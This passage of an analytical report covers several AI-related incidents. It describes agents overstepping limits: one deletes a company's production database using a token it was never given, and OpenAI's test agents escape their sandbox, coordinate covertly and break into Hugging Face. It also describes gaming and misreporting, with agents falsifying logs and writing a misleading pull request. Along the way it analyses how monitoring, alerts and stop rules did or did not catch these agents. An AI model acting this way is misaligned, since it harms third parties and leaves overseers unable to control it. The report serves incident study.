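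Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at a separate location, whether or not a customer has set up its own backups. Abdelwahab reports that the company recovered the database with all the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also describes the data as restored, "apparently in full", and quotes a post by Crane on April 27 announcing the recovery. The deletion had seemed to destroy three months of bookings, but the data was reported recovered about three days later, with no permanent loss reported.

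Crane's first post describes the loss as it looked on Saturday, before the data was recovered, so many later retellings would be wrong if they stopped there. The incident still did harm, because by then the rental companies had lost a weekend to emergency paperwork and PocketOS had run its business from an old copy. A backup limits how much data a company loses, but customers still wait while someone finds and restores it.

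### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent began its reply by quoting a profane instruction never to guess, then continued, "and that's exactly what I did." It said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken every principle it had been given. Crane presented this as a written confession, and many news stories repeated it.

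A language model produces an answer like this the way it produces any other text, by generating words that fit the conversation so far. That conversation presumably included the command, its result, the project's rules and a question from an upset user. An apology that lists broken rules is a likely response to such material, whatever led to the deletion. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, a short item from The Verge, advises caution for this reason.

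Other evidence supports some of the statements in the reply. Railway confirms that the agent sent the delete request. Crane confirms that nobody had asked for a deletion, and says the rules in the reply match the project's rules and Cursor's published instructions. The claim that the agent "guessed" has no such support. A log of the text the model generated before it sent the command would be better evidence, though such text can also be an incomplete guide to what a model does.

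The reply is also an unreliable guide to the rules. The rule it quotes forbids destructive *git* commands, which control the software that tracks changes to code, and deleting a disk at a hosting provider is not a git command. The rule's intent clearly covers the deletion, but determining whether the agent disobeyed an explicit instruction requires reading the instructions themselves.

Several security executives quoted by Alger (2026), in *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent*, largely take the agent's reply at face value. Nicole Carignan of the security firm Darktrace says that the agent "intentionally disregarded" its instructions, but no one knows whether it did so intentionally. If the agent believed that the volume belonged to staging, deleting the wrong volume was an honest mistake. Taking a token from an unrelated file and using it to delete something, without being asked, is closer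 to wrongdoing, because most developers would consider it obvious that an agent should not do this. Carignan is still right that written instructions guide a model but cannot block a command.

### Backups, reach and speed

PocketOS suffered far more than Amazon, a much larger company. Cost Explorer is a reporting tool, and a customer who cannot see a spending chart today can usually look tomorrow, but PocketOS's database held the only complete record of who had booked which car. The token also gave access to everything in PocketOS's Railway account, while the damage at Amazon stayed within one service in one region. Amazon has not disclosed what else the engineer's misconfigured role, and therefore Kiro, could have deleted, so the role may have allowed wider damage.

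The two deletions also differed in what people had to restore. Engineers can rebuild servers and settings if they have kept the instructions for building them, and no report mentions lost data at Cost Explorer. PocketOS lost customer bookings, which can be restored only from a copy, and it recovered using one that the agent's request had not destroyed. In a case that Nolan describes, Claude Code erased engineer Alexey Grigorev's live system, including years of course data that he recovered only with help from AWS. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse outcome, in which an agent reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work, leaving the show unable to air.

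Backups help only with deletion. If an agent exposes private data, as happened after the bad advice at Meta, restoring an old copy doesn't undo the exposure.

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which left no realistic chance for someone to read an alert and step in. It is not known how long Kiro's deletion at Amazon took, because the 13-hour figure covers the outage. Carignan notes that monitoring would probably have flagged the PocketOS deletion, but that an alert alone doesn't prevent anything. Crane reacted quickly, but this could not reduce the harm because the data was already gone. When an error destroys data immediately, recovery time can matter more than detection time.

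Railway has since changed its API to wait 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume. If this delay had existed in April, Crane could have cancelled the deletion within minutes, and the incident would have been limited to a short outage. This may be the most useful of the changes that followed the two cases, because it works even when nobody reviewed the command. However, someone must notice the deletion within two days, which is likely when a whole business stops working but less likely when an agent deletes an archive that people open once a year.

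The delay also protects against only some kinds of data loss. In a post on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad reported that a command inside a live database had wiped a business's bookings and financial records. The post does not mention an agent. docrocket-mad had read about PocketOS and asked for the same recovery. The accepted answer was that Railway could not reverse the command, because the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid instruction. An agent with a database password could send the same instruction. As of December 2026, Railway's *Backups* page still warned that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. A customer who wants a copy beyond an agent's reach would therefore be wise to keep one with another provider, under a password that the agent cannot find.

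## A pricing error that passed every review at Moonwell

The mistake at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, passed several layers of review, whereas the deletions at Amazon and PocketOS took effect without a second person's approval. In February 2026, Moonwell activated a change that valued one of its tokens at about $1 instead of $2,200. Traders' bots took collateral worth about $2.4 million from borrowers, and Moonwell was left with $1.78 million of loans that nobody was likely to repay. Critics blamed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the change history lists the model as a co-author, but the published evidence does not show that Claude wrote the faulty setting.

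### How a loan on Moonwell works

Moonwell is a lending service run by programs on blockchains, which are public records that many computers maintain together. Anyone can deposit one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow another, and the programs enforce the terms automatically. According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the service held around $90 million at the time.

A borrower's collateral must stay worth more than the loan. If its value falls too far, the programs let anyone repay some of the debt and take a matching amount of the collateral at a discount. This is called liquidation, and bots do most of it because the fastest one gets the discount. Liquidation normally protects the people whose money Moonwell lends out by recovering the loan while the collateral still covers it.

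The programs need up-to-date prices to do this. They get them from an oracle, a service that brings outside data onto the blockchain, because a program on a blockchain cannot look up a price on a website. A wrong price from an oracle therefore has the same effect on borrowers as a real crash.

### The missing multiplication

The token in question was cbETH, which the exchange Coinbase issues to customers who stake ether, meaning that they lock it up to help run the Ethereum network and earn rewards. Because of those rewards, one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. Ether cost about $1,960, so the price in dollars needed one multiplication:

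1.12 ether per cbETH × $1,960 per ether ≈ $2,195 per cbETH

On February 15, Moonwell activated proposal MIP-X43, which switched its main markets to a new type of oracle contract. Fast traders can profit by acting first on a price update, and the new contracts would let Moonwell keep some of that profit. But the new setting for cbETH supplied only its price in ETH, 1.12, and Moonwell's programs read it as $1.12.

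Suppose a borrower had deposited 10 cbETH, worth $21,950, and borrowed $10,000. The loan was safe until the change, when the programs began to value the collateral at $11.20. A bot could then repay about $11 of the debt and take all 10 tokens. The borrower would still owe about $9,989, but this would be bad debt, because the borrower would have no collateral left to recover and so little reason to pay.

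The bots took 1,096 cbETH this way. CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026) puts its value at $2.44 million. At $1.12 per cbETH, the bots would have repaid only about $1,200 of debt for it.

Other users exploited the false price by borrowing cbETH. If the rules let someone borrow 80% of their collateral's value, a user who deposited $100 could borrow 71 cbETH, worth over $150,000, then keep the tokens and abandon the deposit. Debts in cbETH made up about $1.03 million of the $1.78 million. If most of those debts came from such users, this borrowing cost Moonwell more than the liquidations did, although the liquidations did more harm to its ordinary borrowers.

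### What each review examined

A core contributor with the username anajuliabit submitted the change as pull request 578. The fullest account of what happened next is *Moonwell*, an anonymous article on Rekt, a site that covers cryptocurrency losses.

GitHub's Copilot, an AI tool that can review code, examined all four changed files and left four comments, but it did not catch the wrong price. The faulty setting was probably hard to spot from the text alone. Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy later asked Claude which oracle address in the pull request was incorrect, which suggests that the mistake was a wrong entry in a list of settings rather than a visibly incomplete formula. Blockchain addresses are long strings of letters and numbers. This one apparently led to a genuine oracle that supplied a correct exchange rate, but in ether rather than the dollars Moonwell needed. The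 programs handle prices as numbers without units, so nothing in the software would have rejected the ether rate.

Human reviewers then approved the pull request. Rekt does not record who they were, how long they took or what they checked, so it is unclear whether they studied the cbETH setting and misjudged it or did not look at it closely. They had the same difficulty as Copilot, and most of the change was routine. They may also have been short of time. Protos reports that the contributor's GitHub profile showed over 1,000 commits (saved batches of edits) in a week, or about one every four minutes in a 60-hour week. Many of those commits may have been tiny or automatic, and the count does not measure their quality, but no colleague could have read so many with care.

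The pull request also included tests. One checked that the oracle's price was greater than zero, which would catch a negative or missing price, but the wrong price of 1.12 passed. Ohtamaa, whom Protos quotes, noted that "there was no test case for price sanity", meaning a test of whether a price is anywhere near the real one.

It is unclear whether a security auditor ever examined the change. Moonwell had paid for audits before, but an audit covers a fixed list of files. Halborn's *Contracts V2 Updates*, a report on an earlier version of Moonwell's code, excludes later features and any changes outside the listed ones. It does cover a file named ChainlinkCompositeOracle. A composite oracle combines several feeds, as the cbETH price requires. An auditor could therefore have confirmed that Moonwell's code multiplied two prices correctly, but that would not have helped when a later proposal left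 the multiplication out.

The final review was a vote by holders of Moonwell's own token, WELL, who decide on changes to the service. They passed MIP-X43 with 99.1% in favour. This mostly shows support for the proposal's purpose rather than confidence in its code. Nobody has published how many of the voters read the code, and token holders need no technical knowledge to vote. They could also reasonably assume that the developers had already checked the details.

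The change passed at least four checks, but none of them compared the resulting price with the price on an exchange. The reviewers and voters judged a description of the change or its code, and the test checked only the sign of the price. Adding reviews helps much less when they tend to miss the same errors than when they fail independently, and a fifth reviewer reading the same four files might well have missed this error too.

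### Four minutes to respond, five days to correct

Rekt's timeline does not give the date of the merge, but activation probably came at least several days later, because the vote followed the merge and Moonwell's rules require oracle changes to go through five days of voting and waiting. The faulty setting was presumably public during that time, and anyone who checked it could have raised the alarm.

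The proposal took effect at 18:01 UTC on February 15, and bots began liquidating loans in the same block (a batch of transactions that a blockchain records together). Monitoring systems detected the discrepancy, and about four minutes after activation, Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, cut the cbETH borrowing limit to almost zero.

The people responding read the warning correctly and acted fast, but they stopped only new borrowing. The price was still wrong, so the bots could keep liquidating existing loans. Correcting it required "a five-day governance voting and timelock period, which could not be bypassed", according to Moonwell's incident report, quoted by Protos. (A timelock is a compulsory wait before a change takes effect.) Even if Moonwell had proposed the correction immediately, a vote could not have restored the right price until about February 20. CoinDesk described an error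 that "lasted only minutes", which fits the borrowing, but the price stayed wrong for longer.

The delay gives users time to notice a malicious change and withdraw their money if someone gains enough votes to pass one. Moonwell's rules applied the same wait to repairs. That is sensible when a repair might itself be an attack, but it leads to losses when the price is obviously wrong. A narrower emergency power to pause liquidations without setting any prices would have avoided much of this conflict, though it would also have protected loans that really had gone bad.

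A quicker correction would probably have saved less than the five days suggest. By Rekt's account, the bots had already taken the 1,096 cbETH when Anthias Labs cut the limit. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) describes a later plan that put losses at about $2.68 million among 181 borrowers up to February 18. The plan valued cbETH at $2,200, so the bots must have taken at least 1,218 tokens in all. If both figures are right, up to nine-tenths of the cbETH was taken in the first four minutes. The article is partly AI-written, so its figures deserve some caution, but they are consistent with the other accounts.

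If token holders agreed, the plan would pay the borrowers about $310,000 at once and the rest over up to 12 months from Moonwell's future income. The average loss was nearly $15,000, and the first payment would cover less than an eighth of it. Adding these losses to the bad debt would exaggerate the damage because the two partly overlap. A borrower who never repays has lost the collateral but kept the borrowed money.

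### Whether Claude wrote the faulty setting

The dispute over AI began on February 17, when Pashov, who audits blockchain programs, posted that "Claude Opus 4.6 wrote vulnerable code". In the post, which ForkLog reproduces, he also asked whether this was the first hack of "vibe-coded" Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. Vibe coding usually means accepting an AI's code with little checking. Pashov's evidence was a line in the project's history that listed Claude as a co-author.

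Rekt's list of Claude's contributions does not include the cbETH price setting. Claude's edits corrected how the code validated one type of number, avoided creating the same oracle twice, removed unused code and improved the test for negative prices. Rekt concludes that "The AI made the error", but its list does not support that. On this evidence, Claude worked on other parts of the change and did not point out the faulty setting. Nobody has shown whether a person or an AI wrote that setting.

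Claude may still have written it. Rekt's list could be incomplete, and a co-author line applies to a whole commit without marking who wrote which part. The line can also overstate or understate how much an AI contributed. Some coding tools add it automatically, even if the developer typed most of the code, and a developer can copy an AI's suggestion into a file without crediting the AI.

Moonwell could help show whether the contributor or Claude made the error by identifying the commit that first contained the wrong address and publishing the instructions Claude received for it. Even with a complete record, both might share the fault. If the contributor chose the wrong oracle and Claude copied its address into the settings, the contributor made the mistake and Claude failed to question it. If Claude chose the oracle, the contributor still submitted the result under their own name. Either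 way, the error took effect only because the later reviews missed it.

Pashov soon took a milder view, noting that a person decides what to do with an AI's code and reviews it. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, he also conceded that even a senior developer could have made the mistake, and criticised the project's testing instead. This correction is fair, since engineers confused units long before they had AI. Moonwell had also already lost about $5.4 million to two other pricing failures in October and November 2025, which the published accounts do not connect to AI. But one incident cannot show whether developers who use AI make such mistakes more often.

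Patrick Collins of the security firm Cyfrin blamed AI for a different reason, saying it is "really good at convincing you that your code is good". Claude's careful edits around the faulty setting may have made reviewers less alert, but no reviewer has said so, and a wrong address looks the same whether a person or a model typed it. Collins's argument is stronger for long passages of new code, where a clear style and confident comments can hide a mistake in the logic.

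The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* classifies the case as an AI incident because an AI helped to write the code, but notes that a human could have introduced the flaw. Like the OECD monitor's page on Meta, its text is AI-generated. Its summary says that Claude "co-authored faulty code". Claude did co-author the pull request as a whole, but readers could easily take this to mean that it wrote the faulty setting. A researcher who used such entries to estimate how often AI writes dangerous code would include at least one case where nobody has established that AI wrote the dangerous part. The incident is much better evidence about reviews, because Claude, Copilot, the human reviewers and the voters clearly all failed to stop the error.

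### The test that would have caught it

A developer could have found the mistake before the vote by running the whole proposal on a copy of the blockchain and reading the price of every token. In *The Moonwell Oracle Exploit*, a blogger who writes as ohmygod suggests requiring each price to be within 5% of the market price. For cbETH, that would have allowed prices from about $2,090 to $2,310. The proposal set a price of $1.12, which would have failed even a test that allowed prices to be wrong by a factor of ten.

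This is called an end-to-end test because it checks the final result instead of the individual steps. Like the access test that could have exposed the bad advice at Meta, it works even if the person running it doesn't know where the mistake is. Ohtamaa pointed out that Claude can write such tests, so a lack of developer time is a weak excuse for leaving them out.

The market price in the test must come from a separate source, such as an exchange that quotes cbETH in dollars. If a developer calculated the expected price from the same faulty settings, the two prices would match and the test would pass. A tool or person that writes both the settings and the test could easily make this mistake.

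Ohtamaa's question to Claude is not a good substitute for this test. Ohtamaa told Claude that an address was incorrect and had made the ether rate wrong, which nobody knew during the original review. Even if Claude found the fault with that help, it might have missed it if asked only to review the pull request. A reviewer can compare every price with the market without knowing that anything is wrong.

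A test before the vote also cannot catch a price that goes wrong later. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* describes how, in November 2025, an oracle already in use suddenly valued a token called wrsETH at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. An attacker began borrowing against it within 30 seconds. Moonwell's programs could have stopped this only by comparing prices continuously and refusing to act on an absurd one. The same check would have blocked the liquidations in February even if every reviewer had missed the error.

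Neither check would reliably stop someone who manipulates the market price itself. In August 2026, an attacker drained almost $9 million from Moonwell by manipulating the price of a token called MAMO (Harrison, 2026, *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*). If the exchanges show the same false price, comparing the lender's price with theirs won't reveal the error, so the lender has to limit how much anyone can borrow against a token this easy to manipulate.

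## Warnings misjudged before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Unlike the reviewers at Moonwell, who saw nothing wrong with a faulty setting, OpenAI staff noticed a problem in 2026 but misjudged how serious it was. Agents that the company was training and testing had found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet from an environment that should have prevented both. In July, about 700 agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen signs of the problem in late May, on June 27 and on July 5.

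Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), released on August 26. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its staff favourably, although it admits that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings, but outside researchers studied only the agents' behaviour, so the account of who at OpenAI knew what is largely the company's own.

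### A hacking test with the safeguards off

In July the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, the agent attacks a target program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To see the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public products from carrying out cyberattacks.

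That left the sandbox as the main protection. A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer that runs an agent's commands without letting them affect anything outside. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, and OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" in its first statement on the incident, on July 21. But agents often need to install software, so the sandboxes shared an internal service called Artifactory, which had an internet connection and could fetch packages. This service also linked agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

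About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. These estimates come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that research AI risks.

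The agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness in the target program. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt, but Wijk and colleagues found the instructions clear on this point. Attacking Hugging Face was therefore wrongdoing rather than an honest mistake. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" before returning to its goal.

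### The first escapes, in May

The trouble began in training on May 8, two months before the break-in. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but the task was unintentionally impossible because the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed.

OpenAI does not report that anyone noticed this near miss at the time, so there was probably no human judgement to criticise. To catch it, OpenAI would have needed a monitor that looked for failed attempts to get out as well as successful ones.

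Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. On May 26, agents reached the internet through Artifactory for the first time. That day they also used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and created a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July break-in, but the agents were already using other people's accounts without permission.

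Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found several instances of forbidden internet access. The sandbox was safe only if agents could not reach the internet or each other, and the team had now seen them do both. Someone could still have taken the sighting for a badly configured training run or a model using a tool in an odd way. OpenAI has not identified the team or said whom it told.

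The team could have interpreted the sighting better without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. It needed to treat the sighting as a failure of containment, pause the training runs that relied on that containment and find out how many other agents had got out. This response would have been expensive, since training runs use a lot of computing power, but it would have come more than six weeks before the break-in.

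The delay also affected the model itself, because wrongdoing that goes unnoticed in training can become more frequent. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, and OpenAI found that some agents had earned rewards after getting round the limits of their environment. Such rewards make a model more likely to do so again. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the rate of this behaviour rose as training went on. The model had also trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open.

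OpenAI's executives may have had a more general warning. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story carried by Business Standard, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

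The Times saw the messages, so the exchange is well supported. It doesn't show that the executives knew about any escape, because the complaint was about weak monitoring and didn't mention a message board. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every security concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to Yang's Chinese-language summary for DoNews (2026). Both accounts could be accurate, since employees can have a channel for concerns even if the people who read them are unwilling to delay a release.

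### The alert of June 27

On the evening of June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to a port sweep, a scan that checks many machines for an open connection. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory to leave messages for each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

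The responders investigated the activity and correctly identified where it came from, but drew the wrong conclusion. This was an error of judgement rather than a missed warning. The engineer in the online shop example made the same kind of error when they linked an alert to the analysts' new report and closed the alert.

Security monitoring largely works by spotting unusual behaviour. A port sweep is alarming on an ordinary office network because few employees have reason to run one, but scans and attempted break-ins are expected in a test that asks thousands of agents to attack software. Suppose ExploitGym sets off 200 alerts in a month, and 199 of them come from agents attacking their assigned targets. A responder who closes every alert as "just the test" will be right 99.5% of the time but will miss the one real incident, and each harmless alert will make the habit seem more reasonable.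 OpenAI has not published the real numbers, but responders can form this habit wherever false alarms look like real ones.

Staff knew from the explanation "it's the test" who was scanning the network, but not whether the agents had stayed inside the test. To find that out, they had to compare what the agents were attacking with the targets assigned in the task. Artifactory was part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, not one of the assigned targets.

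Besides the scan, the responders knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating, which ExploitGym does not require. If they had stopped the run on June 27, it would have ended two days before the first confirmed case of agents running their own code inside Artifactory and two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Some of this judgment relies on hindsight. The on-call staff probably did not know that the agents had administrator control, since by OpenAI's account responders first found evidence of it on July 5. It is not publicly known how many alerts the on-call staff were handling or whether they had the authority to halt another team's work. Stopping a test may also have taken a lot of work, because OpenAI began building a company-wide tool for it only after the incident. Tired staff may well accept a believable explanation when the alternative is a slow, unpopular shutdown.

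### The restart on July 7

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it failed late on July 4. An alert the next day led to a second investigation, and this time the responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and tools for running commands. They concluded that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory.

OpenAI took the service offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. It then rebuilt the service and reported the weakness to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

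The repair fixed one weakness, but the agents were still looking for others. They were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8 and had a new message board by that afternoon. Someone who knew only about the hacked server could reasonably have expected the repair to work, but the events of May 26 and June 27 showed agents repeatedly getting around their limits and gave good reason to expect another attempt.

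According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. The company's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), repeats this without explaining why, and adds that OpenAI is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response. The team that saw the activity in late May may not have told the leaders. The June finding is harder to excuse, because the company's own security responders had made it only eight days earlier. The summary's timeline omits that finding, with no entries between June 26 and July 4.

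Part of the problem seems to be that nobody was clearly responsible for handling this kind of event. OpenAI writes that agents' behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories". A researcher who sees agents passing notes may consider it a curious result of training, while a security engineer may see harmless noise from a known test. Each may decide it isn't worth reporting to the other. OpenAI is only now developing a list of agent behaviours that staff must escalate, which suggests it had no agreed list at the time.

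On July 5 the responders could have searched for earlier alerts involving Artifactory, which should have led them to the one from June 27. They had also preserved the old service's storage, which probably still contained the agents' messages. Reading a few dozen of these would have shown that the agents were cooperating. The rebuilt service started without the messages, which had been the most visible sign of the problem.

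Wijk and colleagues report that the new ExploitGym experiments after the restart involved at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. OpenAI could have tested the repair at much lower risk with a few hundred closely watched agents. It could also have loaded the necessary packages in advance and disconnected Artifactory from the internet. This would have slowed research, but it was possible, since OpenAI removed Artifactory from the test environment altogether after July 20.

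### Two days inside Hugging Face

On July 10, an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet and shared them on the message board. Early on July 11, agents obtained confidential data from one of Hugging Face's production servers, and that afternoon they ran their own commands on a production server. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single server process to having administrator access in several groups of servers. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13.

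OpenAI reports the following damage:

- At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories, some private data and credentials for several internal systems.
- Elsewhere, they used a customer's account at an unnamed storage service and broke into an application that another customer was running on the cloud provider Modal.
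- At OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, on July 19. These included credentials for the sensors of the company's own security monitoring tool.

OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products. An agent also opened a pull request to change Hugging Face's private code, with a description that misleadingly made the change look innocent. The pull request was closed without being merged.

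OpenAI did not know about the intrusion while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI had more reason than most companies to suspect itself. It was running thousands of agents trained to be persistent on hacking tasks, and twelve days earlier its responders had found that such agents had taken over an internal server. Searching its network records for traffic to Hugging Face might have exposed the connection. Stopping the tests on July 17 would have been too late to prevent the break-in, but it would probably have protected the 956 secrets.

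The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's credentials. Agents read the secrets at 14:43. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. Staff interpreted this warning correctly, but the agents did serious damage while staff were working out what it meant.

The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its break-in, and that it had come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

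Hugging Face was exposed for a little over two days before it ended the exposure itself. Luck may also have helped. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about 01:30 on July 12, and they might have done more damage if they had continued until the next day. Wijk and colleagues don't know why these agents stopped, but suspect that an outside process ended them.

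### What the outside investigators found

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% took part, so the problem was widespread.

Even so, the attackers were a small share of all the agents in the tests. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, a supervisor who picked 50 of their records at random would have had about a 70% chance of including at least one attacker's. But many records are millions of tokens (fragments of words) long, more than several novels, so no person could check 50 of them during a test without software.

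The investigation also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They expected it to check how they had obtained each flag, but OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. A supervisor who watched only the scores would have learned nothing about the attack.

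Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The May 8 attempt had also started with an impossible task. A simple precaution might be to remove tasks that nobody can solve or to let agents report that they are stuck without penalty.

About 7% of the records also contained log entries that agents had deliberately falsified. These were small experiments, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. But a human reviewer reading the same entries would also have seen fake commands and results.

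The three researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI, and the company set the period they could examine. Nearly all their material dated from July 7 or later. Their scope excluded the events in May, the theft of OpenAI's secrets, the quality of its safeguards and the company's own investigation. The researchers therefore cannot confirm or contradict OpenAI's account of what staff did before the break-in.

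OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' text, although the researchers say it removed nothing important without a note saying so. They took no payment beyond free computing credits. They admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The investigation's greatest weakness was its dependence on AI. The researchers didn't have time to read the roughly 1,300 records themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they caught only later, such as omitting a large amount of data from an early chart. In one summary, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. The researchers could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The count of 1,200 seems fairly reliable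 because it closely matches the result of a simple text search for agents that used the board. The count of 700 is less certain if it depends on an AI's judgement of what each agent was doing.

### Whether better monitoring would have caught it

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the attack. One of them, auto-review, has a second model check an agent's riskier actions before they take effect, and then block them or ask the user. Auto-review was not running during the tests, but OpenAI later tried it on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

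After the incident, OpenAI extended chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a model reads the reasoning an agent writes as it works, to its training runs and tests. The company also says that the system running in August would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team "more than a day" before the breach.

This is plausible, because the agents were very open in their reasoning. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also found that monitoring a model's reasoning was usually much more effective than monitoring only its actions and final answers.

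But it is easier to detect an attack that one already understands. OpenAI improved its review methods with this incident in mind, and its report does not give the number of false alarms they produce. The timing is also less impressive than it sounds. Agents first obtained Hugging Face's confidential data early on July 11, so an alarm on the evening of July 9 would fit the claim, even though the agents had by then been on the internet for almost two days.

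The claim also doesn't account for how staff would have responded to the alarm. They had already received alerts on June 27 and July 5, before the one OpenAI describes. An alarm on July 9 would have helped only if someone had stopped the test. The alarm might have been more persuasive than a port sweep, since it could have quoted an agent's plan to attack another company, but nobody can test how staff who were tired or hurried would have responded.

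OpenAI has promised "significantly more compute resources" for this monitoring but has not published its cost, which will grow with the number of agents and the length of their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits on 1,300 records, or about $300 each. At that rate, checking 30,000 agents would cost about $9 million. The true figure is probably far lower, because the researchers analysed the same records repeatedly, while a monitor could read each one once with a cheaper model. OpenAI acknowledged in July that tighter controls also slow research.

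A monitor that works on July's agents may not work as well on later ones. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay from September 2026, argues that OpenAI's newer Astra model is harder to monitor than its predecessors. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents.

### New rules for stopping a test

OpenAI's most useful change may be its new rule that staff must pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On June 27, the on-call staff could let the test continue because they had found a likely explanation. Under the new rule, tracing the scan to ExploitGym would not have been enough, because it did not show that the agents had stayed within their task.

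The rule might also have limited the damage on July 19. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. With another 30 minutes to decide, staff would have paused the test by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. This assumes that staff can stop a test at once, so the new tool for halting tests matters as much as the rule. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

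Too many false alarms could ruin this arrangement. If 199 alerts out of 200 are harmless, staff will interrupt a lot of legitimate research, and their colleagues will press them to declare alarms false more quickly. Staff could then declare alarms "conclusively" false on little evidence. OpenAI would need to track how often staff dismiss alerts and check a sample of those decisions afterwards.

OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, so that information doesn't get lost between teams. The list includes attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which the internal team saw in late May. OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must join a response and who can decide to pause or restart a test.

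Other changes depend less on human judgement. OpenAI is putting high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network isolation, with no route to the internet. If such barriers had worked in July, Hugging Face would have been safe even if the on-call staff misread the June alert. But the agents had already broken through controls that OpenAI trusted, so the company will need to keep testing the new ones.

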